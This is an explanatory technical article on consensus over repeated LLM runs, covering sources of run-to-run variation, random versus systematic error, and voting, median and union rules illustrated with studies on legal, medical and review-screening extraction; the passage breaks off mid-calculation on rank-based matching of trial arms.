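# Consensus over repeated LLM runs: what voting corrects, what it costs, and why shared errors survive it

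## Why repeated runs differ, and the two kinds of error

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use LLMs to answer questions, estimate quantities, grade other models' work and extract structured data from documents. An LLM often gives different answers to the same prompt, so people commonly run the prompt several times and keep the answer that most attempts share, or the median if the answers are numbers. A *run* is one complete answer, generated afresh without access to the others. An *item* is the question, field or record that a run addresses. A *consensus* is the single output computed from several runs on one item by vote, median or another fixed rule.

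How much a consensus can improve on one run depends on why the runs differ, and on what they have in common.

### How a model draws an answer

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

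where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token, usually by drawing at random according to these probabilities.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy example with four candidate tokens scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the top candidate has a probability of 0.637, so a sampling decoder picks another token more than a third of the time. With the same scores, the top candidate's probability rises to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at a temperature of 2.

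The model then adds the chosen token to the text and computes the next scores from the longer text. An early difference can therefore change everything after it. Often only the wording changes, but in an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a few tokens can turn a database query for active accounts into one for active or pending accounts, which returns different records.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is determined entirely by a starting value called the seed. Using the same seed, model, prompt, software and hardware reproduces a sampled answer exactly. A customer of a hosted model controls only some of these conditions.

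### Why temperature zero does not settle it

As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top-scoring token. The formula is undefined at zero, so software handles that setting by always taking the top token. This procedure has no random step, so one would expect repeated runs to give identical answers.

Hosted models can return different texts for the same request even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 runs began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed.

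The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch whose size depends on traffic, and the software chooses its order of addition partly by batch size. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. The computation is deterministic, so the same batch gives the same result every time, but customers can't see or control which other requests are in their batch.

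Such small changes matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's top choice of token when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), all among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. Rerunning the text alone changed nothing. Even a low rate per token can affect many answers, because each answer has many tokens. In the same paper's tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes when the model had not had the special training the paper proposes.

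Caching, like traffic, can make repeated runs differ. Servers often store the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. This changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, and *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) documents answers that differ for this reason even when each request runs alone.

People who run a model on their own machines can remove most of this variation. When Thinking Machines Lab used software that keeps the order of addition the same whatever the batch, all 1,000 of its answers were identical. This makes the model slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Customers of some hosted models cannot even set the temperature to zero. A thread on OpenAI's developer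 forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message that rejects every value except the default of 1, and Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

### Two runs over the same court judgments

Differences between runs matter for data extraction if they change the extracted fields, as they did in a study of Italian tax courts. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V3, an inexpensive general-purpose model, to split about 330,000 judgments into separate legal issues and list the laws and precedents relevant to each. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed, then processed 50 of the judgments a second time under the same settings. A tax-law expert matched the two outputs by content.

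They measured agreement with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals twice the number of entries two lists share divided by the combined length of the lists. The first run found 78 issues, the second found 83, and 63 matched, so F1 is 2 × 63 / (78 + 83), or 78.3%. Two human experts who separately annotated 20 of the judgments reached 88.1%.

The two runs agreed less on citations, with an F1 of 73.2% within the matched issues, against 97.1% for the experts. In 7 of the 63 matched issues, the runs had no citations in common. They divided only 30 of the 50 judgments into the same issues.

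The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. The experts listed citations for issues that the model had already worded, so they worked from the same question, while each run worked from its own version. The runs' citations are also raw output, whereas the finished pipeline filters out citations not found in the judgment. Before filtering, 11.7% of the model's citations were fabricated. Even if no two runs fabricated the same citation, deleting all the fabricated ones would raise agreement only to about 83%, by a rough calculation from the published counts. The gap on issues is less certain than the gap on citations, because with only 20 judgments the 95% confidence interval for the experts' figure runs from 79.2% to 97.8%.

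### Random and systematic error

When runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete, but runs that agree can still all be wrong. Suppose a model has to count the legal references in two judgments that each contain exactly 20. The counts below are invented.

| True count: 20 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Median | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment A | 18 | 21 | 20 | 23 | 19 | 20 | 0 |
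| Judgment B | 14 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 14 | −6 |

On judgment A, the runs scatter around the true count. A single run is off by 1.4 references on average, but the median of the five is correct. On judgment B, the runs cluster around a wrong value, as they might if every run skipped the references in the footnotes, and adding more runs would still give 14. Judgment B also has higher *stability*, which is how much runs agree on the same item, whether or not they are right. Anyone who mistook stability for accuracy would therefore trust the wrong count more.

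*Random error* is the part of an error that changes from run to run on the same item. *Systematic error*, or bias, is the part that all runs on the item share. For numbers one can write run $i$ as

$$x_i = t + b + e_i$$

where $t$ is the truth, $b$ the systematic error and $e_i$ a random error that averages to zero over many runs. Averaging shrinks the contribution of the $e_i$ and leaves $b$ where it was. For answers that are categories or names, the systematic case is the one where the model's most likely answer is wrong. Most real errors are a mixture.

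The legal study contains both kinds of error. The two runs found 1.56 and 1.66 issues per judgment, while the two experts, who annotated 35 judgments each, found 2.09 and 1.77. The model was prompted to expect "typically one or two" main issues, and Piccioli and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to that instruction. A third run with the same prompt would very likely fall short too.

The citation figures are harder to interpret. Agreement between the two runs (73.2%) is about the same as agreement between the model and either expert (73.8% and 74.8%), and Piccioli and colleagues conclude that the model's own randomness accounts for a substantial part of the gap between model and experts. That seems right, but the same figures also suggest that some errors are shared, with both runs tending to pick up and miss the same citations. Measured against the experts, about 72% of the model's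 citations were correct, and the model found about 76% of those it should have found. If the two runs' errors were independent, only about 55% of one run's citations (0.72 × 0.76) would be both correct and present in the other run, and wrong citations would seldom match. The observed agreement was well above that. This is only a rough check, because the samples differ and the filter complicates the comparison.

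### What independence means here

Statistical arguments for voting need the votes to be independent, and repeated LLM runs on a single item usually are. The prompt and the model together define a probability for every possible answer, and each fresh run is a new draw from that distribution. Someone who already knows the distribution therefore learns nothing about the second run's answer from seeing the first. Runs may not be independent if a later run's conversation history includes an earlier run, or if a fixed seed reproduces the same draws. At temperature zero, the small remaining differences come from server conditions, which requests sent at the same moment may share.

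*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats repeated runs as a way to estimate the model's answer distribution for one question. As the number of runs grows, the vote settles on the most likely answer in that distribution. The paper calls this the "true" distribution. That term can mislead, since it refers to how the model actually answers, and the model's most likely answer may be false.

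Temperature changes the distribution from which answers are sampled. On math problems, Li and colleagues found that raising the temperature made single runs less accurate but made a vote over very many runs more accurate, often with the best result at a temperature near 1. With only a few runs, a lower temperature did better because the votes concentrated faster. They warn that a low temperature may also amplify the model's biases.

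Across many items, the correctness of two runs is correlated, because the runs on each item share the item, the prompt and the model. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of easy items, which any run gets right 90% of the time, and hard items, which any run gets right 30% of the time. One run is right on 60% of all items. Two runs are both right on 45%, the average of 81% for easy items and 9% for hard ones, whereas they would both be right on 36% if correctness were independent across the dataset. If the first run is right, the item is more likely to be easy, so the chance that the second is also right rises from 60% to 75%.

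This is *between-run correlation*, which means that, across many items, correctness in one run predicts correctness in another. It arises even though every draw on every item was independent. A calculation that uses the 60% from the whole dataset and treats the runs as independent will therefore overestimate the benefit of voting.

### Where the method comes from

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each is wrong more than half the time, that chance falls toward zero.

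For LLMs, the method became popular under the name self-consistency, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced for multi-step reasoning problems. Wang, Wei and colleagues gave the model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). They then sampled many outputs for the same question, whereas earlier work had taken a single output by always choosing the most likely token. They kept only the final answer from each output and chose the most frequent one.

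The procedure relies on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that errors are mostly random, in the sense used above. A hard problem may have several valid routes to the same answer, while mistaken reasoning can go wrong in many ways and should seldom reach the same wrong answer twice. The hypothesis is plausible for arithmetic, where a slip can produce almost any number. It is less obvious for extraction, where a document may contain a tempting wrong figure next to the correct one. Later studies have found that wrong answers often coincide.

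Voting over 40 sampled outputs per question raised the GSM8K score of PaLM-540B, then one of Google's largest models, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The same model gained only 1.7 points on a test of commonsense questions, and LaMDA-137B, a smaller Google model, stayed at 8.2% on a letter-manipulation task. The GSM8K gain doesn't carry over to current models, since a model that solves nearly every such problem in a single run leaves few errors for a vote to correct.

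Wang and colleagues also noted that their vote needs answers from a fixed set, so that a program can tell when two outputs are the same. This limit matters a good deal for extraction. Final numbers are easy to compare, but when every run worded its list of legal issues differently, a tax-law expert had to decide which issues matched.

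## Rules for combining answers: votes, medians and unions

A combining rule takes several answers to one item and returns one output, or none. Different rules can return different outputs from the same runs, and the choice affects which kind of mistake becomes more common. Before counting votes, a program has to decide which answers are the same.

### Deciding which answers are equal

A program that compares text character by character treats "€12,000", "12.000 euro" and "EUR 12k" as three different answers, so three runs that agree look like a three-way split. Normalisation avoids this by rewriting every answer in a common form before the count, with one number format, one unit and one spelling of each name. Rounding to the nearest thousand would go too far, because it would merge 12,000 and 12,400, which may be different figures in the document.

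The test for whether two answers match depends on the task. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025), multiple-choice answers match if they select the same option, and mathematical answers match if they are equivalent. For free text, another LLM can judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

In *Noise or Nuance*, Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2025) compared two ways of deciding which answers are the same, using an LLM and matching exact strings. They gave Qwen3 8B, a small open model, the first part of a fact, such as a country and the relation "shares a land border with", and asked it to supply the rest. On a sample of 100 such prompts, keeping only the answers that appeared at least twice gave an F1 of 0.205 with LLM matching and 0.147 with string matching. String matching did no better than keeping every answer, which scored 0.152. Clay and colleagues attribute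 the difference between the two methods to cases like "NYC" and "New York City", which an LLM can recognise as the same place.

Better matching may explain only part of the gain. A filter only removes answers, so it shouldn't raise recall, the share of correct answers that the system returns. But recall rose from 0.310 to 0.341 with LLM matching, and Clay and colleagues suspect that the LLM introduced new answers while merging existing ones. At the separate task of extracting answers from the surrounding text, fixed text patterns did much better than an LLM (F1 of 0.283 against 0.133). It therefore seems sensible to use fixed rules for formats and units, use an LLM only for names and phrasing, and check that every merged answer appeared in at least one run.

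### Five runs, several outputs

In this invented example, five runs read a tax judgment and extract the penalty in euros and the articles of law it cites. The judgment contains three figures that could be the penalty. Each run ranks them and rates its confidence in its first choice.

| Run | Penalty, from most to least likely | Confidence in first choice | Articles cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000; 14,000; 18,000 | 0.90 | 5, 7 |
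| 2 | 18,000; 14,000; 12,000 | 0.70 | 5, 7, 12 |
| 3 | 14,000; 18,000; 12,000 | 0.95 | 5, 9 |
| 4 | 12,000; 14,000; 18,000 | 0.80 | 5, 7 |
| 5 | 18,000; 14,000; 12,000 | 0.60 | 5, 12 |

| Rule | What happens | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 12,000 and 18,000 have two votes each | Tie |
| Strict majority | No figure has three votes | None |
| Unanimity | The runs differ | None |
| Instant run-off | 14,000 drops out and its vote passes to 18,000, which wins 3 to 2 | 18,000 |
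| Borda count | 14,000 gets 11 points, 18,000 gets 10 and 12,000 gets 9 | 14,000 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 12,000 gets 1.70, 18,000 gets 1.30 and 14,000 gets 0.95 | 12,000 |
| Median | The middle of the five first choices | 14,000 |
| Mean | 74,000 / 5 | 14,800 |
| Union of lists | Articles in at least one run | 5, 7, 9, 12 |
| Intersection of lists | Articles in every run | 5 |
| Threshold of three | Articles in at least three runs | 5, 7 |

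Each of the three figures wins under some rule, and the mean is a fourth figure that no run gave.

### Counting first choices

Plurality voting returns the most common answer, however few votes it has. The correct answer can win with well under half the votes if the other votes are split among several wrong answers. It loses when one wrong answer is more common. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) notes that this typically happens on hard problems that a single run gets right less than half the time.

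A strict majority needs more than half the votes, and unanimity needs all of them. When the votes fall short, both rules can abstain, which leaves the field blank or sends it to a person. The remaining answers are more reliable, but there are fewer of them. *Automated structured data extraction from intraoperative echocardiography reports using large language models* compares these rules on 600 heart-ultrasound reports, with one vote from each of five open models. When all five agreed, their answer was correct for 99.4% of pre-surgery values and 97.9% of post-surgery values. Plurality yielded more values and had the highest raw accuracy, at 96.1% and 93.7%. An abstaining rule's accuracy therefore means little without the share of items it answered.

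### Using rankings and confidence

Ranked votes use more of each run's output. Instant run-off repeatedly drops the answer with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each run's next remaining choice, until one answer has more than half. With $m$ candidates, a Borda count gives $m$ points for a first place, $m-1$ for a second place and so on. Borda favors answers that are rarely ranked last, so 14,000 wins in the example with only one first choice. This helps when the runs split their first choices between two wrong figures and all rank the right one second, but it hurts when the second choice is plausible but wrong.

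Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested both rules and a third, mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for a first place, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third. In the example, this rule picks 18,000, which averages 0.633 against 0.600 for each of the other answers. On six question-answering datasets, with eight runs per question, replacing a plain vote with mean reciprocal rank raised the average accuracy of two models with about 3 billion parameters from 62.5% to 65.8% and from 60.1% to 65.1%. Some of this gain may come from the prompt, whose worked examples led the model to assess every option before ranking them. Kostina et al. (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, found that combining three models' rankings of the values expressed in ethnographic material improved the results almost equally with a Borda count and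 a majority vote.

A confidence-weighted vote gives more influence to runs with higher confidence scores. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) turn these scores into weights with a softmax, the same formula that turns token scores into probabilities, and choose the answer with the largest total weight. The softmax temperature $T$ controls how much confidence matters and is separate from the sampling temperature. If $T$ is very large, all runs weigh the same, as in a plain vote. If $T$ is close to zero, the run with the highest confidence score determines the answer, which would be 14,000 in the example.

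In their tests, the best confidence score came from a follow-up prompt that asked the model whether its answer was correct. The score was the probability of a positive reply. When each vote was weighted by this score, ten runs were as accurate as 18.6 runs with a plain vote, averaged over nine open models and four datasets.

Weights help only if they differ between right and wrong answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and whose confidence is always 0.95 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated because it matches how often the model is right, but it can't change the result of any vote because all answers to a question get the same weight. In their data, the authors compared pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same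 question. The best method scored the right answer higher in 62.3% of pairs, and the best-calibrated method did so in 52.2%, where guessing would give 50%. According to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, confidence signals often fail to separate right answers from wrong ones on difficult problems, so weighting may help least on the problems where plain voting most needs improvement.

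### Means and medians for numbers

The mean depends on the size of every answer, so one bad value can badly distort it. If run 2 misread 18,000 as 180,000, the mean would jump from 14,800 to 47,200, while the median would stay at 14,000. For measuring how much the runs vary, *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) recommends the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the answers from their own median. The misreading would leave it at 2,000 but raise the standard deviation from about 3,000 to about 74,000.

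Another weakness of the mean is that it can return a value that no run gave. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, uses three LLM judges and takes the median of their scores. If two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, which no judge gave. On the two parts of the scoring that need the most case-specific professional judgment, switching to the mean would change more than half of the scores by over 0.05.

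When more than half the runs give exactly the same number, the median is that number, so the median and a strict majority vote can differ only when there is no majority. In those cases, using the median assumes that numbers close together are almost equally right. That is reasonable for an estimate or a count, but it makes little sense when runs copy different figures from a document. If the original penalty was 18,000 and the reduced one was 12,000, another figure in the text, such as 14,000, is no more likely to be right because it falls between them.

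### Lists of entries

When each run returns a list, the rule applies to each entry separately. The union keeps every entry that any run found, the intersection keeps only entries that every run found, and a threshold rule keeps entries found by at least a chosen number of runs. A low threshold keeps correct entries that most runs missed, but also more false ones.

Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction*, used a vote threshold to extract names of crops, genes and traits, and the relations between them, from plant-breeding texts. They ran the model 180 times per document, 60 times with each of three prompts, and kept entries with at least 91 votes. Each run could vote for an entry only once. To decide whether two runs had found the same name, they compared its text, type and which occurrence in the document it referred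 to. On 100 test documents, a score that combines precision and recall rose to 0.521, from 0.480 with one run of each prompt. A threshold of 100 would have scored slightly higher, at 0.529, but much lower or much higher thresholds reduced the score.

A fixed threshold of one vote becomes more lenient as the number of lists grows, because each new list can add false entries but cannot remove any. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence of LLMs for Robust Biomedical QA* (2025) joined lists from different models, and combinations of more than seven models had clearly lower F1 than smaller ones. Joining synonyms is safer than joining entries. In BioASQ, a biomedical question-answering competition, any accepted synonym counts as a hit, so adding "myocardial infarction" to an entry that already reads "heart attack" does not lower precision. *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model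 Combiners for BioASQ* (2026) found that adding whole entries that only one model had proposed raised recall but lowered F1. Lists of whole records are even harder to combine, because the same record may appear at a different position in each run.

### Ties, missing votes and invalid outputs

An odd number of runs prevents ties only when there are two possible answers. Na and Kim (2026), in *ReviewMap*, specified in advance how to handle ties and other irregular votes. They classified 17,654 comments from peer reviews of machine-learning papers by whether each comment assesses a paper's claims and methods or judges how much its contribution matters. A third label, FLAG, covers unclear cases. Three open models each labelled every comment three times. The first stage takes the most common label among each model's three runs, and the second takes a vote across the three models' labels.

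This can give a different result from pooling all nine votes. Suppose one model chooses X in all three runs, and each of the others chooses Y twice and X once. X wins the pooled vote 5 to 4, but Y wins the two-stage vote 2 to 1. The two-stage rule gives every model equal weight, so one very consistent model can't outvote two less consistent ones.

If a model's three runs all differ, its label comes from the first available run. If the three models all differ, as they did on 49 comments, a fixed order of models determines the label. These tie-breaks are arbitrary but reproducible, and Na and Kim keep the vote counts so that users can find the contested labels. On 470 comments that five people also labelled, the consensus matched the most common human label 95.8% of the time when the three models agreed and 56.5% when they did not.

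Na and Kim leave missing outputs out of the count. Treating them as FLAG would turn a technical failure into a judgment about the comment. When a run labels the same comment twice, they keep the last label, and they discard labels for comments that do not exist. For finer yes-or-no attributes, they require at least two agreeing votes at each stage and otherwise record "unresolved", so a single remaining vote can't decide the result. This left 1,115 comments with at least one unresolved attribute. In data extraction, "The document gives no penalty" should similarly count as a vote because it is an answer, but a blank field in an output that broke off halfway should not.

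Two rules that look equivalent can treat missing votes in opposite ways. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 LLMs check whether other models' outputs are valid, and they tend to approve too many. One rule rejects an output if at least four LLMs vote "invalid". Another accepts it only if at least ten vote "valid". The rules are nearly the same when every vote is present, but a missing vote in effect counts as "valid" under the first and "invalid" under the second. The first rule worked best. After repairs cut the missing votes from 9.7% to 3.5%, its largest error was 2.8%, compared with 4.8% for a simple majority.

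Voting on each field separately can also produce a record that contradicts itself. In this invented example, tax and penalty add up to the total in every run:

| | Tax | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Run 2 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 13,000 |
| Run 3 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Majority for each field | 10,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |

The majority values do not add up. A program can detect this after the vote and send the record to a person, or it can vote on whole records instead, which produces more ties. Na and Kim found 40 comments whose final labels broke a rule that at least one of two attributes must be "yes". Voting alone can't have caused this, because with two attributes and three voters, the result can break that rule only if at least one of the original runs broke it too.

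Comparing rules later requires a record of the normalised answers and the abstentions. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that knowing which runs were right is not enough. For example, if two of five runs are right, plurality voting succeeds when the three wrong answers all differ but fails when they are the same.

### Trading false positives against misses

In a yes-or-no task, requiring fewer "yes" votes produces more false positives and fewer misses. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, measured this tradeoff in a review of research on the social meaning of gaze. GPT-5.4 screened the titles and abstracts of 1,131 records twice under the same conditions to decide which to keep for full reading. A researcher who read the full texts found 316 eligible records. Both runs kept 247 of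 them, only one run kept 29, and neither kept 40.

| Rule | Eligible records kept (of 316) | All records kept (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| First run alone | 261 (82.6%) | 493 |
| Second run alone | 262 (82.9%) | 509 |
| Union | 276 (87.3%) | 548 |
| Intersection | 247 (78.2%) | 454 |

Combining the first and second runs by union adds 55 records to read, of which 15 (about 27%) are known to be eligible, compared with 53% of the first run's records. The extra reading may still be worthwhile in a literature review, where missing an eligible study is worse than spending some time reading an irrelevant one. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes the same trade-off when a paper passes if any of several models includes it, because each paper gets several chances to pass.

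Two human screenings did much better together. Each found about as many eligible records as one LLM run, but their union found 310 of the 316 (98.1%), with 647 records to read. The people mostly missed different records, while the two LLM runs mostly missed the same ones. The percentages are probably too high for both the people and the LLM, because the researcher read only records kept by at least one of four screenings, which included both human screenings and the first of the two LLM runs.

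The opposite choice makes sense when false positives are the main problem. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had LLMs read an olympiad problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof, and compared their pass-or-fail decisions with a human grader's. Under unanimity, a proof passes only if all three runs of the same model pass it, and any disagreement counts as a fail, not as an abstention. The first three columns of figures show agreement with the human grader on about 200 proofs. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall on 1,000 proofs.

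| Judge | One run (mean of four) | Majority of three | Unanimity of three | Proofs passed, compared with the human grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.810 | 0.824 | 0.849 | 49% more |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.847 | 0.888 | 24% more |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.895 | About the same |

Unanimity helped the two lenient judges. For GPT-OSS-120B, a majority vote brought no gain, while unanimity raised agreement from 0.851 to 0.888. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not pass too many proofs to begin with, and unanimity did slightly worse than a majority vote. The sample is small, and the gap between majority and unanimity for GPT-OSS-120B amounts to about eight proofs, but the pattern is the expected one.

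### Why the runs have to disagree

Let $q$ be the probability that one run passes a given proof. Three independent runs all pass it with probability $q^3$, at least two pass it with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$, and at least one passes it with probability $1-(1-q)^3$.

| Chance that one run passes the proof | All three pass | At least two pass | At least one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.216 | 0.657 |
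| 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.972 | 0.999 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A wrong proof that passes 30% of the time almost never passes every run, so requiring unanimity removes most of the false positives that come from random error. It can't remove a wrong proof that passes every time, however many runs are used. Unanimity also rejects more correct proofs. If the proof in the middle row is correct, unanimity rejects it 27% of the time, compared with 10% for a single run.

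The same limit applies to misses. The two screening runs agreed on 1,037 of the 1,131 records, so choosing between union and intersection could change the outcome for only the other 94. No threshold on these votes can recover the 40 eligible records that both runs dropped unless it also keeps every other record they both dropped.

An asymmetric rule also requires that the model err mostly in one direction on the items being judged. Grayzel repeated the test on ProofBench, a different collection of proofs, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed about 22% fewer proofs than the experts did. Requiring several of its runs to agree on a pass could only have reduced the number of passes further.

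## Matching extracted records by position: a clinical-trial case

Before several runs can vote on a list of records, a program has to match each record in one run to the corresponding record in the others. Vinjamuri, Loperena and colleagues (2026), in *TimeTox*, faced this problem when using LLMs to work out how much of patients' time 644 cancer trials would take up. They sorted the records by one of the extracted numbers and matched them by rank. They also chose between two pipelines by how well repeated runs agreed, and explain why they put agreement ahead of accuracy.

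### What the runs count

Cancer researchers use the term *time toxicity* for the time that treatment takes from the rest of a patient's life. A common measure is the number of contact days, which *Characterizing and Addressing the Financial, Time, and Administrative Burdens of Cancer* defines as days on which patients receive healthcare outside the home. *Evaluating the Time Toxicity of Cancer Treatment in the CCTG CO.17 Trial* (Gupta, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2023) counted a one-hour blood test as one contact day, the same as a day in hospital, and counted several appointments on one date as a single day.

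A trial's protocol, the document that sets out how the trial will run, lists the planned visits in a Schedule of Assessments. This table has a row for each procedure and a column for each visit. Treatment comes in cycles of, say, 21 days, so anyone counting contact days has to convert "day 8 of cycle 2" into a calendar day. One column may stand for many cycles ("C4–C12"), and some visits apply only to one *arm*, a group of patients who receive the same treatment.

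Vinjamuri and colleagues collected 649 protocols, typically 100 to 400 pages long, from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first picked out the pages with the schedule and added a short summary of the trial. This step worked for 644 protocols. Gemini 3.0 Flash then read each shortened file three times at a temperature of 0.1. For every arm, it returned a name, a type and the number of contact days during screening and in the first 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months of the trial. All three runs read the same shortened file, so repeating the extraction could not recover a schedule page that the first step had missed.

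### Matching arms by rank

The model words the arm names differently from run to run. One arm might appear as "Arm A (Pembrolizumab + Chemotherapy)", as "Pembrolizumab + Chemotherapy Arm" and as "Treatment Arm A: Pembro/Chemo". Exact matching would leave three arms with one count each and nothing to take a median of. TimeTox ignores the names and proceeds as follows:

1. Within each run, group the arms by file and by type, which is either "intervention" or "control".
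2. Within each group, sort the arms by their 12-month count.
3. Number the positions in that order.
4. Across the runs, collect the arms with the same file, type and position, and take the median at each of the six time points.

Before the first step, the program standardises the arm types. A placebo arm becomes a control, and an active comparator (an existing treatment that the trial compares with a new one) becomes an intervention.

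The following protocol is invented. It has a placebo arm and two intervention arms, one with the drug pembrolizumab plus chemotherapy and one with pembrolizumab alone. The table shows only two of the six time points.

| Run | Arm name | Type | 3 months | 12 months | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arm A (Pembrolizumab + Chemotherapy) | Intervention | 16 | 31 | 2 |
| 1 | Arm B (Pembrolizumab) | Intervention | 8 | 29 | 1 |
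| 1 | Arm C (Placebo) | Control | 7 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | Pembrolizumab + Chemotherapy Arm | Intervention | 16 | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | Pembrolizumab Monotherapy | Intervention | 8 | 32 | 2 |
| 2 | Placebo Arm | Control | 7 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | Treatment Arm A: Pembro/Chemo | Intervention | 15 | 31 | 2 |
| 3 | Treatment Arm B: Pembro | Intervention | 8 | 28 | 1 |
| 3 | Control: Placebo | Control | 7 | 21 | 1 |

Run 2 lists the two intervention arms in reverse order. Position 1 therefore has 3-month counts of 8, 16 and 8 (median 8) and 12-month counts of 29, 30 and 28 (median 29). Position 2 has 16, 8 and 15 (median 15) and 31, 32 and 31 (median 31). Matching the arms correctly would give medians of 8 and 29 for pembrolizumab alone and 16 and 31 for the combination, so the swap only changed the combination's 3-month median, from 16 to 15 days. Vinjamuri and colleagues argue that the median softens the effect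 of a single swapped run, and here it does. With two arms and three runs, at least two runs always have the arms in the same order.

A missing arm can do more damage. If a run leaves out the arm with the lowest count, every other arm in that group shifts by one position. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well LLMs turn PDF files into structured data, warns that matching by position fails when a list has a different order, omits items or contains spurious ones. Sorting corrects the order but not the omitted or spurious items.

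### What the swap check can miss

Vinjamuri and colleagues checked how often arms trade places, using five runs on each of 100 protocols. They grouped arms by file and type, and only 24 of the 202 groups (11.9%) had more than one arm. The other 178 left little to mix up, provided the runs agreed on each arm's type. Three of the 24 groups showed possible swaps, meaning the 12-month counts at neighbouring positions overlapped across runs. However, 7 of 16 neighbouring pairs (43.8%) had counts within 3 days of each other. They conclude that the rule is robust for most protocols but may mix up arms when several of the same type have similar counts.

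That reading seems fair, but the check can miss swaps because sorting removes some of the evidence. Suppose arm A gets 49 days in one run and 52 in the next, while arm B gets 51 and then 48. The arms have swapped order, but after sorting, position 1 holds 49 and 48 and position 2 holds 51 and 52, so the two ranges don't overlap. If two arms have the same true count and independent random errors, five runs will show no overlap about one time in eight (32 of the 252 equally likely ways to split ten counts into a lower and an upper half). Overlap can also occur without a swap, when both counts are high in one run and low in another. Comparing the drugs mentioned in the names would have checked for swaps more directly.

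The paper also does not explain why there are only 16 pairs. A group with two arms has one neighbouring pair, so 24 groups should have at least 24. Perhaps the analysis used only pairs that appeared in every run. If so, some runs must have left out an arm or given it another type, which would be a bigger problem for this matching rule than a swap.

### Sorting by a noisy count

Matching by rank also sorts the arms by the same noisy count that the consensus is supposed to improve, which makes similar arms look more different than they are. Vinjamuri and colleagues do not discuss this flaw, and the calculation below is not from their paper.

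Suppose two arms of the same type both truly need 50 days. Each run's count for each arm has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 days. In every run the lower count goes to position 1, whichever arm it came from. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a single count is at most $x$. The lower of the two counts exceeds $x$ only if both counts do, so

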